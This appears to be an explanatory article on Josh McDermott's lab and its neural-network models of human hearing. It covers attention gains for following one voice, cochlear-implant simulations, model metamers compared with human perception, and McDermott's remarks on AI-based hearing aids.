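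The method borrows an idea from neuroscience. When an animal or a person attends to something, nerve cells tuned to its features respond more strongly, as if something had multiplied their activity. The researchers first ran the cue through the network and averaged each feature's activation over time, which gives a value *m*. They converted *m* into a multiplier, or gain:

*g* = *θ*₁ + (1 − *θ*₁) / (1 + e^(−*θ*₂(*m* − *θ*₃)))

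They then ran the mixture through the same network and multiplied each feature by its gain. If a feature is strong in the cue, *m* is well above the threshold *θ*₃ and the gain is close to 1. If the feature is weak, the gain falls toward *θ*₁. For example, if *θ*₁ is 0.2 and the cue is a low voice, features that represent high pitch keep only about a fifth of their strength. *θ*₂ sets how sharply the gain changes around the threshold. The next step rescales all the activations together, so the features of the cued voice become stronger relative to the rest. The network learned the three *θ* values for each stage along with its other weights.

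The researchers trained the network on nearly four million simulated scenes with one to six competing sounds. In half of them, the competing sounds came from the same place as the target voice, so the network could not rely on location alone. So that the results would not depend on a single design, they trained 13 architectures and averaged the results of the best ten.

In the first comparison, 195 people did the task online with the same signal in both ears. They recognized about as many words as the model, and both did better when the competing talker was of the other sex or spoke Mandarin instead of English. People and the model both sometimes reported the competing talker's word, more often when the target voice was relatively quiet or the talkers were of the same sex. Griffith and colleagues suggest that some of these errors are unavoidable because similar voices share too many features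 for gains to separate them. People made slightly more of these errors than the model did, perhaps because their attention lapses.

Like people, the model also did better when the voices came from different places, even when the separation was an illusion produced by the precedence effect. The researchers then tested the model on every combination of target and distractor positions, far more than they could have tried with people. Separating the voices horizontally helped the model much more than separating them vertically, and an experiment with 33 people in a room of loudspeakers confirmed this. The model also predicted that a voice off to one side would need a wider separation than a voice straight ahead, which an experiment with 28 people confirmed. McDermott described the model to MIT News as "an engine for discovery." These predictions are stronger evidence than the earlier matches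 because the researchers did not know the human results in advance.

People did somewhat better than the model in both loudspeaker experiments. They started at about its level and improved with practice, whereas the model's weights stayed fixed.

To find out whether the gains mattered, the researchers trained versions of the network with the gains moved or removed, and compared each with people across 200 experimental conditions:

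| Where the gains act | *r*² with human results | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Every stage, before the rescaling | 0.964 | 0.074 |
| Simulated cochlea only | 0.916 | 0.134 |
| Every stage, after the rescaling | 0.874 | 0.172 |
| Nowhere; the cue is an extra input | 0.858 | 0.164 |
| Last stage only | 0.445 | 0.219 |

The typical error is the root-mean-square difference between the model's and people's proportions of responses. The full model applied gains at every stage, but the target voice stood out from the mixture only in the later stages. Similarly, brain studies find that people's nonprimary auditory cortex represents an attended voice more strongly.

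The study supports the claim that multiplicative gains are enough to produce much of the human pattern in a network. That is narrower than the MIT News report that the team had worked out how the brain focuses on one voice. Griffith and colleagues acknowledged that a larger network without built-in gains could probably learn to produce the same pattern with enough data. Their model also needs a recording of the voice to follow, while a person can be told to listen to the woman on the left.

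### Cochlear implants and confidence

A cochlear implant bypasses damaged cells in the ear and stimulates the auditory nerve with electrodes. Some users can hold a phone conversation, but others understand much less, and it is hard to tell how much the device, the nerve or the brain is responsible. In a 2025 preprint, Banerjee and colleagues simulated the nerve's response to an implant and retrained networks to recognize words and locate sounds from it. A fully retrained network should come close to the best result the device allows.

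To recognize half the words, the retrained network needed speech to be about 8 decibels stronger relative to the noise than a normal-hearing network did. Its localization errors were about three times as large, and it made almost no use of time differences between the ears. The best human implant users did about as well as the network on both tasks, and many did much worse. The processing methods of the three main manufacturers gave similar results. Current from each electrode spreads along the cochlea and blurs the frequencies together, and narrowing this spread reduced the 8-decibel deficit by 3 to 4 decibels.

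The researchers then looked at why many users do worse than the network. When they silenced 90 percent of the simulated nerve fibers and retrained the network, it recognized only slightly fewer words. When they retrained only its later stages, it did much worse, and with no retraining it recognized almost nothing. This suggests that differences in how well users' brains adapt may matter more than nerve loss. But some people understand a little speech as soon as doctors switch on their implant, which the network could not do without retraining. Retraining is therefore at best a rough model of how the brain adapts.

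Another preprint, *Task-optimized models of sensory uncertainty reproduce human confidence judgments* (Govindarajan, Alavilli and McDermott, 2025), examines how sure people are of what they hear. The researchers built a sound-localization network that gives a probability distribution over directions instead of a single answer. The broader the distribution, the less certain the network is about where the sound came from. They trained it only on the true locations of sounds, not on people's confidence ratings, yet its uncertainty reproduced human confidence judgments.

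## Where do the models differ from human listeners, and what has he said about AI?

Most comparisons between the lab's networks and people use natural sounds, similar to those the networks were trained on. A network could match people on these sounds while responding to different features. To look for such differences, McDermott's lab makes artificial sounds and images called model metamers.

Two stimuli are metamers if they differ physically but look or sound the same to an observer. In the best-known example, a suitable mixture of red, green and blue light can match the color of any single wavelength. According to MIT News' *Differences between deep neural networks and human perception* (2019), nineteenth-century scientists inferred from this that the eye has three kinds of detector for bright light. A model metamer is a synthetic stimulus that produces nearly the same activations at one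 stage of a computer model as a natural stimulus does. The method for generating model metamers is closely related to McDermott's texture synthesis, but uses a network's activations in place of the summary statistics.

### How to make a model metamer

To make a metamer of a spoken word, the researchers run a recording through a trained network and save the activations *A* at one stage. They then feed in random noise, which produces different activations *A*′, and calculate the normalized distance between the two:

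‖*A* − *A*′‖ / ‖*A*‖

The double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. A distance of 0 is a perfect match. The program changes the sound and keeps the network's weights fixed, whereas training changes the weights. At each step it calculates how small changes to the noise would affect the distance, then adjusts the noise slightly to reduce the distance. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) used 24,000 steps for each metamer.

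Signals pass through these networks in one direction, so if two sounds produce the same activations at one stage, they also produce the same activations at every later stage and the same output. The metamer can therefore differ from the original in any way that no longer affects the activations at that stage.

Recognizing a word involves ignoring other information, such as the speaker's identity or intonation. Researchers call this invariance. If a network ignores only what people ignore, people should hear the same word in the metamer. If they hear noise, the network ignores something that people need.

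Feather and her coauthors tested only whether people recognized the word or object in the metamer, which did not have to sound identical to the original. This is an easier test to pass, because people notice many differences that leave a word unchanged, and a network trained only on words need not preserve them. Passing it proves little by itself, since a network that copied its input unchanged would also pass.

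### Unrecognizable sounds and images

Jenelle Feather, then a graduate student in the lab, presented the first results in December 2019 at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. Her paper with Durango and colleagues, *Metamers of Neural Networks Reveal Divergence from Human Perceptual Systems*, showed that people generally could not recognize metamers from the networks' deepest stages. The team made these metamers more recognizable by modifying the networks. For the larger study in 2023, Feather and McDermott worked with Guillaume Leclerc, a graduate student at MIT, and Aleksander Mądry, a professor of computing there.

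They tested ten standard vision networks and two auditory ones. Three of the vision networks ranked first, second and fourth at the time on a benchmark of how well models predict responses in the visual system. In the image experiments, 22 people saw metamers from five of the vision networks, and 21 saw metamers from the other five, which had trained on larger datasets. Each image appeared for 0.3 seconds, and participants chose from 16 categories, such as bear or bicycle. In the speech experiment, 20 people heard two-second clips and typed the word in the middle, choosing from 793 possible words. Random guessing would be right about 6 percent of the time for images and almost never for words.

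In earlier laboratory tests, people had identified 89 percent of natural images and 86 percent of natural speech clips, and the online participants did about as well. They could also recognize metamers from early stages, which closely resembled the originals. They did worse on metamers from later stages, scoring near chance on the images, and the late speech metamers sounded like noise. The networks still recognized their own metamers as well as they recognized the originals.

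The researchers then tried several changes to the networks:

| Change | Effect on how well people recognized the metamers |
|---|---|
| Training on images without labels | Some improvement at middle stages, but still near chance at the last |
| Training on images with altered textures, to make the network rely more on shape | No improvement |
| Adversarial training on images | Better for every network tested |
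| Adversarial training on sound waveforms | Better in four of five cases |
| Adversarial training on the simulated cochlea's output | Better than with waveforms |
| Filtering out fine detail before the network reduces an image's resolution | Much better at middle stages, little change at the last |

A carefully chosen change to an image, too small for people to notice, can make a neural network misclassify it. In adversarial training, researchers generate such changes and teach the network to give the right answer anyway. Training with random changes of the same size did not make metamers as recognizable as adversarial training did.

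Even with these changes, people recognized late-stage metamers from every network less often than natural images or sounds. Feather said in MIT News' *Study: Deep neural networks don't see the world the way we do* (2023) that the team did not know why adversarial training helps. Among 25 vision networks trained this way, those that best resisted adversarial changes did not have significantly more recognizable metamers (*ρ* = 0.31, *P* = 0.099).

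The researchers also gave each network's metamers to the other networks, which generally failed to recognize late-stage metamers from a standard vision network. Across 219 stages of vision networks and 144 stages of auditory ones, people usually recognized a stage's metamers if other networks did. This suggests that each network learns to ignore some things that neither people nor other networks ignore. Feather and colleagues call these "idiosyncratic invariances." They pointed out that current networks have so many adjustable weights that many different solutions fit the same training data. Two networks can agree on natural sounds and still respond differently to unusual ones.

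### Is the method at fault?

Flaws in how the program makes the metamers probably don't explain why people fail to recognize them. The program never matches the activations exactly, so the researchers used only metamers that met two conditions. A metamer's activations had to match the original's more closely than would happen by chance, judged on three measures against a million random pairs of natural stimuli. The network also had to give it the same label as the original. Most matches were nearly perfect, and the remaining variation did not predict which metamers people recognized. Other ways of running the optimization changed how the images looked, but recognition stayed poor. Favoring smooth images improved recognition somewhat for one vision network, though less than adversarial training did.

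The program may also find some kinds of metamer more easily than others. The researchers acknowledged that this could distort comparisons between networks, but it cannot explain the main result. If a network treats a burst of noise as equivalent to a spoken word, its invariances differ from people's, however the researchers found the noise.

Other groups have since built on the method. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) extends it to networks that analyze graphs. In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025), Lukas, Mueller and colleagues made images that match several vision networks at once. Their program adjusted an image for ten steps to match one network, then did the same for the next, and repeated the cycle 4,000 times. With a group of four convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the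 whole image, even the late-stage metamers were recognizable. On average, other networks labeled about 42 percent of late-stage metamers correctly, compared with less than 20 percent in most previous experiments. Groups of transformers, another type of network, did less well.

These results fit the idea of idiosyncratic invariances, because matching several networks rules out many changes that leave only one network's response the same. Any single network would still respond to the unrecognizable images as matches. Lukas and colleagues scored the metamers with other networks and measures of image quality, without a human experiment, and they did not test sounds.

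People might have idiosyncratic invariances of their own, but researchers cannot check this in the same way because making a metamer requires a full readout of the system's activations. Feather and colleagues replied that changes in training had greatly reduced the networks' idiosyncrasies, and that recognition therefore does not require them.

Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2025), in *MAME*, called the model-metamer approach indirect and tried to find human metamers instead. They altered natural images in directions taken from a network and used each viewer's answers to find how large a change could be before it became visible. Viewers were less sensitive to changes based on the network's early features than to those based on its late ones. Kamao and colleagues concluded that the early stages match human vision less well, whereas Feather and colleagues found the largest differences at late stages.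 Both results can be right, because Kamao's viewers judged whether images looked different, while Feather's participants named what was in them.

### Predicting the brain without matching people

A network can fail the metamer test badly and still predict brain responses well. The lab tested such predictions for 19 audio networks in *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses*. Greta Tuckute, Feather and their coauthors took nine networks from other groups, trained ten themselves, and compared them all with fMRI responses to the same 165 everyday sounds in two groups of 8 and 20 listeners.

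Fifteen of the networks predicted the responses better than an older model with a single stage of filters. These included all of the lab's own networks but only about half of the others, and some of the rest did much worse than the older model. Training on speech in noise produced better predictions than training on clean speech, and training on three tasks at once produced the best. Networks trained to name musical genres, the task in the lab's 2018 study, predicted the brain's music component less well than networks trained to label a wide range of sounds from YouTube videos. No network accounted for all of the responses.

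Pepino, Riera and colleagues (2025), in *Better audio representations are more brain-like*, extended the comparison to 36 models. Recent networks that had learned without labels to fill in missing parts of speech, music and other recordings predicted brain responses best. Models that did better across six listening tasks also tended to predict brain responses better, with correlations above 0.7.

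A network can predict brain responses well without having human-like invariances, for two reasons. First, when researchers fit the predictions, units that have nothing in common with the brain get weights near zero, so they barely affect the score. Second, the predictions depend on which sounds the researchers use. If a brain region responds to one feature of speech and a network unit responds to another, the unit will still predict the region's response well when the two features nearly always occur together in natural sounds. But a metamer made from noise may contain only the unit's feature, in which case the network identifies a word and a listener hears noise.

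Feather and colleagues tested 17 auditory networks and found that, across auditory cortex as a whole, how well a network predicted brain responses was unrelated to how well people recognized its metamers (*ρ* = −0.06). The correlation was higher in a speech-selective region (*ρ* = 0.58), but it was not significant after correction for multiple tests. A model that fails the metamer test may still have features that are present in the brain. For example, there is good evidence that listeners use time-averaged statistics, although matching those statistics does not produce recognizable speech.

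The researchers suggested that the brain may keep the word and the speaker's identity separate, so that a listener can use either, instead of achieving invariance by discarding information. A network trained only to name words can discard information about the voice, so training on several tasks might help. Generative models, which estimate how likely a sound would be given a possible cause, might also help, but when the paper appeared, nobody knew how to build ones that recognized things as well as people do.

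### Everyday sounds and current machines

In a March 2026 preprint, Alavilli and McDermott looked for differences in how people and models recognize everyday sounds. They played 196 people scenes containing one to five sounds, then asked whether a particular kind of sound, such as coughing, had been present. People did worse as the number of sounds increased, and so did all the models. Across the 51 kinds of sound, five of the six neural networks did significantly worse than people, but the best one did not.

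In a second experiment, 170 people heard single sounds with 68 distortions, including echoes, clipping and the removal of some frequencies. The models mostly had trouble with the same distortions as people, but every model did worse than people overall. The gap was especially large when the researchers removed frequencies. Alavilli and McDermott suggested that the training recordings varied too little in this respect, since people often hear sounds through walls and windows and from many distances.

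The best network in the 2026 preprint recognized undistorted everyday sounds about as well as people, and the lab's selective listening model came close to people at following one voice. MIT News was therefore too broad, by today's standards, when it wrote in May 2021 that even the most sophisticated models could not match human hearing at tasks such as following a conversation in a noisy restaurant. People still have an advantage under less familiar conditions, as the distortion results show. In *Seeing Sound, Hearing Sight* (2025), people also did better than a range of AI models at locating sounds in scenes with both pictures and audio, including scenes where the two conflicted.

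An accurate model also does not necessarily hear as people do. *Hearing Like Humans?* (2026) tests how closely eight AI models that process speech match people's judgments of sound symbolism, the tendency to match a word like "bouba" to a rounded shape and "kiki" to a pointed one. The best model's correlation with human ratings was 0.47, where the highest possible given the ratings' reliability was 0.84. Three models showed no significant correlation.

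### What he has said about AI and hearing aids

In interviews, McDermott has discussed AI mainly as a way to model hearing and improve hearing devices. His lab's list of selected publications, which runs to April 2026, has no titles about AI safety, risk or governance, and his research on hearing doesn't show what he thinks about them.

In April 2018 he told MIT News that neural networks were the first machine systems that could do sensory tasks that matter to people "at human levels." He said researchers had struggled to understand this type of processing partly because they had no good way to model it. After the metamer results, he put more emphasis on testing such models, telling MIT News in October 2023 that the metamer test should become part of "a battery of tests" for them. In March 2026 he told MIT News that the earlier models' inability to take a cue had been "a real limitation."

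His main practical aim is to help people with hearing loss. In May 2021 he described their treatments as "OK, but they're not great." He told MIT News that a good enough model of hearing would let researchers design a program that processes incoming sound to make it easier for people to tell what someone said or where a sound came from. He expected that everyone would eventually have personalized hearing aids and said his lab was working on the algorithms.

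The metamer results suggest a problem with this plan, because a program that changes speech to make it easier for a model to recognize may produce something a person does not recognize. Feather and colleagues warned that mismatched invariances would probably hinder this kind of use. By March 2026 the lab was also using its selective listening model to simulate hearing through a cochlear implant, hoping to help implant users focus on one voice in noise.

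In May 2026 McDermott commented on a brain-controlled hearing system from Nima Mesgarani's lab at Columbia University, which he did not help develop. Four hospital patients, who already had electrodes in their brains for epilepsy treatment, listened to two conversations at once. The system detected from activity in each patient's auditory cortex which conversation the patient was following and made it louder. It identified the correct conversation up to 90 percent of the time, according to NPR's *A brain-controlled system may help listeners with hearing loss cut through the noise* (2026).

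Hamilton (2026) reported in *New research may lead to hearing aids with the ability to select* that McDermott considered the study strong evidence that the approach works. But all four patients had typical hearing, and McDermott said it was an "open question" whether the system could tell what people with hearing loss were attending to, because their brain signals are weaker. He said current hearing aids are fairly good at reducing background noise but cannot tell which of several voices to amplify. He suggested another approach, in which an AI system could study a wearer's behavior and predict which voice the person wants to hear.
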